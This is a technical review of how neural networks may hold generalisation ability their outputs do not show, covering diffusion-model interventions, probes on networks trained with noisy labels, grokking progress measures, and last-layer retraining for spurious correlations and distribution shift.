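With ordinary requests for small blue circles, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never learned to draw them. With either intervention, all five runs produced them from about 6,000 steps, when the path turned, but not before. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely, also worked only after the turn.

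The gap between ordinary requests and interventions also appeared in other tests. In one, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the training descriptions of red triangles, then asked for blue triangles. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In another, they trained a model on photographs of celebrities and asked for women with hats, a combination missing from the training set. Ordinary requests mostly produced women without hats, even after two million steps. Interventions on the hidden state began to produce hats at about 500,000 steps.

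Park and colleagues propose that the part of the network that draws the image learns to combine factors first, and the part that processes the request catches up later. To test this, they inserted the request-processing part from the end of training into earlier copies of the model. In some runs but not others, these copies drew small blue circles at about the same stage as with the other interventions, so support for the explanation is mixed.

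### What an intervention adds to a probe

Suppose a linear probe could read both "small" and "blue" from the diffusion model's hidden state while the model kept drawing small red circles. The probe's success, like that of any probe, wouldn't show that the model's later layers can use the information.

In an intervention, researchers change the hidden state and let the network's own remaining layers produce the picture, with their weights unchanged. If a small blue circle appears, those layers can draw one from at least one hidden state. Causal tests are also useful for checking probes because they give direct evidence of what the network can do.

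The intervention may supply the ability itself. If researchers could choose the final layer's activations freely, they could make an untrained network output almost any picture. Success is therefore informative only if the change is simple and the network still does most of the computation. Park and colleagues' definition of a capability does not exclude this problem, because it does not restrict how the capability is brought out.

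The changes follow fixed directions for blue and large, and contain no instructions about where to place pixels. The same changes failed when applied before about 6,000 training steps. If the changes had supplied the whole ability, they should have worked at any stage, so something in the network must have changed during training.

The way the researchers chose the strength of the changes is a weaker point. They tried 16 combinations of α and β, using four values of each, and for overprompting they reported the best accuracy from five colour settings. Picking the best of several attempts favours the intervention over a single ordinary request. Choosing the strength on one training run and testing it on the others would be more convincing.

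The success may also have a more modest explanation. Suppose an ordinary request for blue moves the colour of a small circle only 40% of the way from red to blue, so the classifier labels it red. A request twice as strong might move the colour 80% of the way, and the classifier would label it blue. In that case the model already responds in the right direction but too weakly, much like the language models whose margins ranked statements correctly but stayed on one side of the threshold. That would still be a real finding about the network, but a smaller one than showing that the model could draw small blue circles all along.

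Later work has extended the idea to pretrained models. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes a method that finds typical examples of each factor in the distribution a diffusion model has learned, combines them mathematically and uses the result to guide image generation. The method produced unseen combinations, which the paper treats as support for the view that the model had already encoded them. The same worry is stronger here because the method itself does the combining.

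### Why the verdicts differ

The experiments gave their networks different information and examined different parts of them:

| Study | Left out of training | What the network receives | What the researchers examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watters and colleagues | Circles in a block of positions | An image | Latent code | The code is right for a gap in the middle |
| Montero and colleagues | One shape in half of the positions or colours | An image | Latent code and picture | Both are wrong |
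| Liang and colleagues | Bumps in a block of positions | The correct coordinates | Hidden states and picture | The picture is wrong despite a correct input |
| Park and colleagues | Small blue circles | The correct size and colour | Picture, with and without a changed conditioning vector | The picture is wrong at first, but a changed vector can correct it |

These findings are compatible because encoders and decoders do different tasks. An encoder has to work out the factors from pixels, and a decoder has to turn factors into pixels. A network can fail at either, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. So in the autoencoder tests, better codes might not have been enough to produce correct pictures.

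The last two studies seem to disagree more, since both supply the correct factors but only Park's team credits its networks with a hidden capability. This is partly because they used different tests. Liang's team gave the decoder the true coordinates, which corresponds to an ordinary request. Applying Park's standard would mean searching for an altered input that makes the same decoder draw the missing bump. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because small blue circles can appear anywhere in the image and the training images light every part of it, whereas the missing bumps lie in a region that stays dark during training.

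In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of missing combinations also matters. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes and scored only the pictures, using fixed rules such as measuring a shape's centre. Models trained on 25% of the possible pairs of position and shape drew the correct shape for 13% of the unseen pairs. This rose to 55% with half of the pairs and 100% with three quarters. Position was at least 97% correct throughout. Shape was also the factor that Montero's autoencoders usually got wrong.

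The number of different colour-shape pairs in training mattered more than the number of images. With about 15,000 training images each time, accuracy on unseen pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared with six or more. Adding images of the same pairs gave no consistent benefit. By this measure, the small blue circle is a hard test because "small" appears with only one colour and "blue" with only one size, even though the training set covers three quarters of the combinations.

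A percentage also doesn't show how the missing combinations are arranged. The dSprites test left out one of three shapes in half of the positions, which is only a sixth of the combinations, and the autoencoders failed. Sethi and colleagues' diffusion models succeeded with a quarter missing. Their missing pairs were sampled from the whole grid, so a shape missing from one position could appear in the next, whereas the dSprites training images had no squares anywhere on the right. The comparison isn't exact, because the diffusion models were also given the factor values, while the autoencoders had to infer them from an image.

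Results from a single training run can be misleading. Liang's team trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, the network blended the images at the two edges of the gap. Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion models to draw arrows at angles from 45 to 315 degrees, then tested them on the rest. Of ten runs with different random seeds, four had an average error below 2 degrees on the new angles and three had errors above 30, so someone who trained only one model could have concluded either that diffusion models learn rotation or that they don't.

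## Networks that fit their training data by memorising

A network with enough weights can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new inputs. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that networks could learn those too. No rule connects random labels to images, so the networks must have memorised them one by one. These networks give poor answers to new images, but the poor answers don't show whether memorising also spoils the hidden states.

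To study memorisation, some researchers shuffle part of the training labels. Others train small networks on arithmetic, where accuracy on unseen inputs can jump long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

### Probes built from wrong labels

Alain and Bengio did not probe networks trained on random labels, because they thought the measurements would be "entirely meaningless". But Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) probed such networks in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained four kinds of image classifier on five standard image collections, in eight pairings. For each pairing, they set a corruption degree p between 0 and 100%. With probability p, they replaced an image's label with one drawn at random from all the classes. The draw sometimes returns the correct label, so with ten classes, a corruption degree of 80% makes 72% of the labels wrong.

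Training continued until the network fitted at least 99% of its labels, or for 500 epochs (passes through the data). The researchers did not use dropout or early stopping, two standard ways to limit memorising, so even the networks trained on correct labels scored lower than usual.

They then built a probe from the same corrupted data, the minimum-angle subspace classifier (MASC). It works as follows:

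1. Take all the training images labelled "cat", many of which show something else, and record their hidden states at one layer.
2. Add the negative of each hidden state, so that the collection centres on zero. Find the directions along which it varies most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. These directions span the subspace for "cat".
3. Do the same for every other label.
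4. For a test image, project the hidden state h onto each subspace, which gives the nearest point in it. Choose the label whose subspace makes the smallest angle with h.

For example, suppose h = (1, 2, 1). The "cat" subspace contains all points of the form (x, y, 0), and the "dog" subspace contains all points of the form (x, 0, z). The projections of h onto these subspaces are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1), at angles of about 24 and 55 degrees to h, so the classifier chooses "cat".

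The table gives the percentage of correctly labelled test images that each network got right, followed by the percentage for the subspace classifier on the network's best layer:

| Network and images | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 / 97 | 73 / 96 | 54 / 95 | 32 / 83 |
| Convolutional network, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 78 / 84 | 61 / 82 | 43 / 80 | 26 / 74 |
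| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 60 / 62 | 46 / 49 | 31 / 39 | 18 / 29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67 / 67 | 52 / 62 | 34 / 58 | 20 / 44 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28 / 38 | 21 / 31 | 10 / 16 | 3 / 5 |

With no corruption, these networks scored 98%, 91%, 75%, 80% and 37%. From 20% to 80% corruption, the probe scored higher than the network when applied to at least one layer in every case except ResNet-18 at 20%. Five other kinds of probe did about as well overall.

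A short calculation makes it less surprising that a probe can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. At p = 80%, real threes make up 28% of the images labelled "3", and each of the other nine digits makes up 8%. If μ₃ is the average hidden state of real threes and μ̄ is the average over all digits, the images labelled "3" have the average

(1 − p)μ₃ + pμ̄.

The noise therefore shrinks the differences between the class averages to a fifth of their size but doesn't change their directions. A probe that relies on these averages can still find the real classes, whereas the network had to fit every label individually. At p = 100% all the averages coincide, and Ketha and Ramaswamy report no advantage for the probe there.

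The formula assumes that mislabelled threes have the same average hidden state as correctly labelled ones. Memorising can break this assumption, because the network has to separate the two groups. When Ketha and Ramaswamy used the best layer's probe to relabel the training images, it corrected 72–94% of the wrong labels for the convolutional network on digits. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, it corrected less than 0.5%, although the same probe was clearly more accurate than AlexNet on test images. AlexNet's hidden states for mislabelled training images had apparently moved to the wrong class, while those for unseen images were much less affected.

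The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the researchers picked the best layer by its accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Someone who had only the corrupted data wouldn't know which layer to use.

### Moving the probe into the network

Networks trained on partly shuffled labels tend to learn the real pattern before they fit the wrong labels, so their test accuracy peaks in the early epochs and then falls. In their study of training dynamics, Ketha and Ramaswamy found that the subspace classifier's accuracy usually rose together with the network's. After the peak, it fell less and levelled off higher. The gap in the table therefore opens late in training, mainly because the network's accuracy falls.

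A network's peak accuracy during training can be higher than the probe's accuracy at the end of training. With 80% corruption, the fully connected network peaked at over 90% on digits, while the final probe scored 83%. But below 60% corruption, the probe on AlexNet's hidden states for CIFAR-100 was more accurate than AlexNet at its peak.

The subspace classifier is not a linear probe. Choosing the smallest angle amounts to choosing the class with the largest value of

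(h·p₁)² + (h·p₂)² + … + (h·p_k)²,

where p₁ to p_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span the class's subspace. Because of the squares, a single linear layer in the network couldn't make the same decision. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore designed a linear alternative, which keeps only the direction of greatest variation for each label. They reverse this direction if the training images with that label have a negative average projection on it. The result is one vector v_c per class, and the probe chooses the class with the largest h·v_c. This often did better than the subspace classifier, especially at high corruption, but it did much worse on the early layers of ResNet-18.

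A linear probe on the last hidden layer has the same form as the network's final step, so its weights can replace the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the final weights for each class with the probe's weights, v_c, and set the biases to zero, so that the network gave the same answers as the probe. In most cases, doing this in the later part of training raised test accuracy without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, where none of the probes on the later layers outperformed the network, and the replacement made the network worse at low corruption.

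In several networks, the edit also lowered accuracy on the partly corrupted training labels to roughly the share of those labels that were correct. A network that classified its training images correctly would score about the same, because its predictions wouldn't match the wrong labels. These networks fit the description of misalignment, where the final hidden state separates the classes but the last layer's weights point in the wrong direction.

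When the researchers made the edit at epoch 40 and trained for another 60 epochs on the same corrupted labels, accuracy often fell again, though it usually stayed above that of an unedited network. The decline is unsurprising, because the training loss still penalises the network for disagreeing with the wrong labels. Each of these tests was a single run.

The amount of latent generalisation a probe finds in the same hidden states also depends heavily on how the probe learns. Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted an ordinary linear probe to the same corrupted labels by minimising log loss. After the early peak, this probe's accuracy often fell with the network's or levelled off below that of the other two probes. They suggest that it does badly because, like the network, it tries to fit the wrong labels.

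Regularisation, which discourages a probe from memorising, may help. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the final hidden states of a ResNet-18, with a strong penalty on large weights. When some of the network's training labels were wrong, the probe was more accurate than the network on correct labels. The gap disappeared when they removed the label noise.

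### The same probes on untrained networks

Ketha and Ramaswamy found that the subspace classifier scored well above chance on the hidden states of untrained networks, whose own answers are no better than chance.

Images of the same class already resemble each other. Two handwritten threes, for example, have many dark pixels in the same places. An untrained layer mixes the pixels with random weights, which preserves much of this resemblance. The probe then learns from its labels which directions belong to which class. Part of any probe's score therefore comes from the images and the probe's own training.

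In the control experiments of Ketha and Ramaswamy, probes on untrained networks generally beat the trained networks' answers once corruption exceeded 20%. So above that level, a probe that beats the network doesn't show that training left anything useful in the hidden states. A better baseline is the same probe on the same network before training.

By that standard, most of the networks learned something. At lower corruption, both new probes were more accurate on the best layer of the trained network than on the best layer of the untrained one, for every pairing in the later paper. At 80% corruption, the subspace classifier did better on the *untrained* network in three of the seven pairings. One of these was the fully connected network on digits. Its contrast in the table, between 32% and 83%, is among the largest, but training had made its hidden states less useful to the subspace classifier.

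The large gaps for ResNet-18 are also mostly unrelated to learning. They come from its first layers, where the probe's accuracy changed little during training. At high corruption, a probe on these layers was more accurate before training than the network ever became. Each of these layers has 16,384 activations, compared with 3,072 numbers in the image, and Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that this large number of dimensions helps the subspace classifier.

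Their linear probe provides better evidence of learning. It scored higher on the trained network than on an untrained one in every case but one, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption. The results therefore support a modest version of the claim, that training on noisy labels usually improves the hidden states and memorising doesn't undo all of that improvement. But at corruption above 20%, the improvement is generally smaller than the gap between the probe's score and that of the network's own answers.

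Ketha and Ramaswamy trained the fully connected network on digits with entirely random labels, then built a subspace classifier using the correct labels. The classifier was 95% accurate. The network could not have learned which digit was which from random labels, so the classifier must have got this information from the correct ones. Even so, classifiers built with correct labels did better on trained networks than on untrained ones in at least one layer of every model.

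### Grokking

Test accuracy falls as memorising proceeds in the shuffled-label experiments, but in grokking it rises after memorising appears to be complete. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic and similar tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes.

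The task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

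The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, much as one adds hours on a clock:

1. It converts each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its maximum value of 1 when c is the correct answer.
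4. It adds these values over several frequencies to get the logit for c.

With one frequency, the margin would be tiny, because the correct answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. But different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the cosines puts the correct answer clearly ahead. This network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of their cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss a lot, and removing everything else lowered it.

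Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two progress measures, which track how far the algorithm has developed. For *restricted loss*, they keep only the five frequencies in the logits (plus a constant) and measure the loss. For *excluded loss*, they remove only those five and measure the loss on the training data. Removing them raises the loss if the network relies on the circular algorithm, but makes little difference if it relies on memorised answers.

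These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm therefore developed over thousands of epochs while neither accuracy nor log loss on the test pairs improved. In the dispute over emergent abilities, by contrast, some of the jumps in performance disappeared when researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score.

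A network can contain a mostly working algorithm and still give wrong answers, because each logit is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Suppose the circular algorithm gives the correct answer a lead of 5 over some wrong answer. If the memorising part adds 20 to the wrong answer's logit on an unfamiliar pair, the wrong answer wins by 15. Removing the memorising part lets the network give the correct answer, much as changing a hidden state let an image generator draw combinations that it didn't yet draw on request. In Nanda and colleagues' network, training removed the memorising part. They trained with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, and the circular algorithm fits the data with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks did not grok.

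Networks can also make hidden progress without first memorising the data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied sparse parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, but the network isn't told which k. With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets of three, and knowing two of the three correct numbers doesn't help predict the label. The networks' error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

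Barak and colleagues show that the network finds the right set of inputs gradually, not by random search. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, has a slightly stronger component for the relevant inputs than for the others, and training amplifies this difference step by step. The loss and the error don't reflect this progress until the signal is strong enough to affect the answers.

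### Whether hidden states change before the answers

Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss only because they had already found the five frequencies by analysing the finished network. Someone watching the network at epoch 5,000 wouldn't have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier saved copies of the network. Such measures can explain a jump after it happens but don't give advance warning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

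Chou and colleagues used measures that don't require knowing the algorithm. Their main measure, the critical dimension, describes how easily a linear boundary can separate the hidden states of different classes. They projected the hidden states onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes are still separable in at least half of the projections. A lower value means that many different linear decoders would work, so the network doesn't need to find one particular decoder.

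They trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations (finding the single reordering that equals two reorderings in a row). In all six combinations of network and task, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy rose sharply. Between about 5% and 50% of the total fall came before that point when measured on unseen inputs, and 20–80% when measured on training inputs.

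This is good evidence that the hidden states change before the jump. But 5% is a small head start, and in such cases nearly all the improvement on unseen inputs came during or after the jump. Chou and colleagues divided training into phases only after the runs had finished, so they didn't test whether the measure could predict the jump. One of the six combinations, the transformer on sparse parity, grokked in only one of three runs.

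They also conclude that before the jump, the last layer's weights move in directions that favour the training inputs. Their evidence is a score for how strongly hidden states cluster by label, which was much higher for training inputs than for unseen ones. But the score doesn't depend on the last layer's weights, so the difference could equally mean that the hidden states did not yet separate the unseen inputs well. In that case, a new last layer would have helped only a little.

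Other measures change at different times. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) compared the vectors that a network uses to represent numbers. Regular stripes appeared in the table of similarities between these vectors after training accuracy peaked and before test accuracy rose. The paper proposes using the stripes to predict grokking. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy. In modular addition, this number stayed high for most of training and fell sharply only close to the jump in test accuracy.

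*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that the representations keep getting simpler after test accuracy has jumped. Measuring their complexity at the moment of the jump gives a value three to five times too high, and can reverse the apparent effect of stronger regularisation.

These findings are compatible if hidden states become useful before they become simple. This happened in Nanda and colleagues' network, where restricted loss began to fall during circuit formation, but the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during the later cleanup phase. Researchers who claim that representations change before behaviour therefore need to specify which property changed and how they define the jump in accuracy, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, raising the accuracy threshold from 95% to 99% can change the measured delay.

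Delayed generalisation can also have a different cause. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits by starting with unusually large weights and training on only 1,000 images. Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the hidden states got worse during the plateau before test accuracy rose, with the accuracy of a linear probe falling and the critical dimension increasing. The accuracy curves look like those for modular addition, where the hidden states improved during the plateau. The network eventually reached about 80% on test images, although a support vector machine, a much older method, can reach nearly 98% on the digits. The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images.

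## Retrained classifiers on frozen features under distribution shift

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained their probes on the same partly wrong labels as the memorising networks they studied. Most work on distribution shift instead trains the probe on labelled examples of the shift, which the network never had. Researchers take an image network that fails on shifted images, fit a linear probe to one of its layers, and use the probe as a new classifier. Accuracy often rises a great deal, but researchers disagree about how much of the improvement is due to the original network.

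### Birds on land and water

The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of images researchers made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, as with a duck on a lake. In the other 240 it doesn't, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 images. The background is a *spurious* feature, because it predicts the label in training but doesn't make a bird a waterbird.

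A network that relies on the background can still have high average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. They then threw away its last layer and fitted a new one to validation images, using equal numbers from each group. They did the same for hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and for two language tasks:

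| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate (MultiNLI) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

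The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. They fell in all four tasks, probably because the spurious feature helps on inputs that resemble most of the training set.

Retraining the last layer can have such a large effect because the network processes the bird and the background almost independently. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's logit for a whole picture is close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the margin in favour of "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3. The margin is −1, so the network misclassifies the picture. If a new last layer gives the background a third of its former weight, the margin becomes 2 − 1 = 1, which corrects the error.

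In one experiment, they kept the network's original last layer. They trained the network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched pictures, and it got only 38.4% of the worst group right. When they showed it the birds on a plain grey background, it got 94% right in the worse of the two classes. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. So the first network could recognise the birds, but a misleading background often had more influence on its predictions.

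### What the new labels contribute

The 92.9% is the score of a new classifier, trained on the network's frozen features using images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The original network still gets a quarter of its worst group wrong. The background helped predict the label in the original training set, but it doesn't in the balanced images. As with a probe trained on labelled night photographs, the high score shows that someone with suitable labels can reuse the network's features, not that the network generalised.

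The balance of the new examples matters more than the retraining itself. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the old ones, which suggested that retraining alone might remove the reliance on backgrounds. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, in both the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original one. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance (the correlation was above 0.9).

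Others give the network more credit, replying that a linear classifier is too simple to account for most of the performance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) make this case in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They trained networks on several styles of image, such as clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested them on a style left out of training. After training a network, they froze it and fitted a new linear classifier using labelled images from every style, including the one left out. They call this "cheating", although they did not use the test images to fit the classifier.

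The cheating classifier scored about 10–15 points higher than the best existing methods. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the styles, but in a few cases the gap was around 5 points. If the frozen features had been wrong for the new style, retraining the whole network should have helped much more than retraining one layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ordinary training may already learn good enough features, and the main difficulty is finding a linear classifier that uses them robustly.

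Rosenfeld and colleagues also checked whether large networks compute so many features that a linear classifier would succeed on almost any such network. They again used data from the test style to retrain the classifier, but on networks that had only general pretraining. This did not ensure good performance, so training on the other styles had contributed something.

The equivalent check on Waterbirds, however, shows that most of the 92.9% worst-group accuracy reflects ImageNet training. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.7%. A network that started from random weights and trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9% after retraining. For hair colour, training on the task itself mattered more. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, features learned from CelebA alone gave 85.0%, and the combination gave 88.3%.

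The balanced labels can't fully explain the improvement either. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

A more artificial experiment shows that features can be useful for something the network never needed to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two small pictures, with a 0 or a 1 on top and a harder image below, such as a 7 or a 9. The label depended on the lower picture, but in one version of the training set the upper digit always matched the label. The network relied entirely on the upper digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A linear classifier trained on the network's frozen features with balanced examples could still tell the 7s from the 9s with 99% accuracy.

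A comparison network was trained on the upper digits alone, and a linear classifier on its features could still tell 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy. When the lower picture was a coat or a dress, the accuracy was 92.1%, about the same as for the first network, which had clothes in its images throughout training. So the results for coats and dresses give no sign that the first network had learned anything about clothes. When 1% or 5% of the first network's training images broke the link between the two pictures, its features gave higher accuracy than the comparison network's for every kind of lower picture.

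Even where good features exist, it can be hard to find the right linear classifier without labels for the shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a method for this. For each training style e, they calculate the mean μₑ and covariance Σₑ of the hidden states h, and replace h with

Σₑ^(−1/2)(h − μₑ).

This gives every style the same average and spread. One linear classifier then learns from all the styles, and the method applies an average of the training adjustments to a new style. On a collection of pictures of household and office objects, the method raised accuracy by about 3 points over an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. On another collection, it lowered accuracy on one style from 66.1% to 62.5%. The gains are much smaller than the cheating classifier's, which suggests that much of that classifier's advantage comes from the additional labels.

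### Classifiers on earlier layers

All these studies read the last hidden layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to the earlier layers too, and included some that never trained on shifted images. They used publicly available networks and, by their count, nine datasets. The shifts were of four kinds:

- a change in how a cue relates to the label, as in CMNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit is misleading;
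- a change in the proportions of groups, as in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, a version with several spurious features;
- noise, blur and similar damage to the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100;
- a change of style, for example from ImageNet photographs to silhouettes.

Uselis and Oh trained the new classifier on labelled shifted images in the *few-shot* tests and only on the original training images in the *zero-shot* tests. The term "few-shot" is rather loose, because the main comparison used the whole validation set. In both kinds of test, they used shifted validation images to pick the best layer from those before the last hidden layer, then tested that layer on other shifted images.

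With plenty of shifted labels, the best earlier layer beat the last hidden layer by the following number of percentage points:

| Test images | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Damaged CIFAR-100 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (worst group) | +6.3 | not given |

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gained almost nothing. The ResNets' advantage didn't depend on the classifier being linear, and it remained when the researchers controlled for the number of activations in each layer. The gain could be much larger with fewer labels. On MultiCelebA, it was 27 points with at most 3% of the shifted examples.

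The zero-shot results are more relevant to what the networks had learned, because the new classifiers used only labels that the networks also had. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% at the last hidden layer to 87.1% at the best earlier layer on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA, and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA. The average gains were about 1 to 5 points for damaged photographs, where output probabilities tend to revert to a constant, and 2 points or less for changes in ImageNet style.

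A few-shot classifier shows that a good boundary between the classes exists. A zero-shot classifier shows that the original training data are enough to find one. The Waterbirds results at the last two hidden layers illustrate the difference:

| Classifier trained on | Second-to-last hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Original training images | 86.7% | 79.4% |

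A linear classifier trained on labeled data from the shifted distribution does equally well on either layer, so the last layer has lost almost nothing that such a classifier could use. The layers differ only when the classifier is trained on the original data. In that case, a classifier trained on the earlier layer does better on the rare combinations of bird and background.

The zero-shot tests still used some information about the shift, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer and training settings by accuracy on shifted validation images. They also compared the best of several earlier layers with a single last layer, which favours the earlier ones. Selecting the best layer can't explain the whole gain, because the second-to-last hidden layer beat the last one in all three group datasets, and a researcher could have chosen that layer in advance.

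The shift in these three datasets is also fairly mild. The Waterbirds training set contains some waterbirds on land, though very few, so this combination was not entirely new to the zero-shot classifiers.

### Why the last hidden layer may do worse

A classifier only has to separate its training classes, so its later layers can discard details that don't help with this. Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is the extreme case. Late in training, the last hidden states of training images in the same class move towards their average. After a complete collapse, every training image of a waterbird would have the same last hidden state, whatever its species, pose or background.

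Hill and colleagues measured this with

NC₁ = (1/C) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the spread of hidden states within classes and Σ_B the spread between the class averages. The trace (tr) adds up the diagonal entries of the product, and † marks a generalised inverse. The measure approaches 0 as the classes collapse. With the usual amount of training, Hill and colleagues saw no clear collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI or CivilComments, and even more than three times as many steps didn't bring the measure to 0. Uselis and Oh used different trained networks, but these findings make neural collapse an unlikely explanation for their gains on Waterbirds and CelebA.

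Masarczyk and colleagues reported the tunnel effect in 2023. The early layers of a network make the training classes linearly separable, and the later layers, the "tunnel", mainly compress the result. On unfamiliar images, linear probes become less accurate deeper in the tunnel, where the hidden states occupy fewer dimensions. The effect can occur without a complete collapse.

Uselis and Oh suggest that the last hidden layer is more sensitive to distribution shifts. They took one group at a time, such as blond men, and compared the average squared distance between its training and test images with the average squared distance among its training images:

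sensitivity = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|.

If the distances are 15 and 10, the sensitivity is 0.5. For small groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, the score was much higher at the last hidden layer than at earlier ones.

But this measure compares images from the same group, so it may not be measuring a shift. If the network has memorised its few training pictures of blond men, the hidden states for those pictures may lie close together while those for new pictures of blond men lie elsewhere. Uselis and Oh mention memorisation of rare examples as a possible cause, and memorisation would explain why the boundary learned from the training images transfers badly.

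Although the gains for vision transformers were small, their last layers don't always work best. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers to its layers for eleven other image datasets. The final layers did well on flowers and ordinary photographs, but worse than the middle layers on images with reduced contrast or heavy noise. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on a dataset before fitting the classifiers, the last layer worked best.

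*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) has no direct measure of distribution shift, so it assumes the shift is larger where the fine-tuned network is less accurate. That accuracy was 99.2% for flowers and 89.6% for photographs with speckle noise. Noise also makes images harder to recognise, so ranking the shifts by accuracy may partly reflect difficulty. Still, the comparison with fine-tuned networks supports the view that late layers specialise in the data they were trained on.

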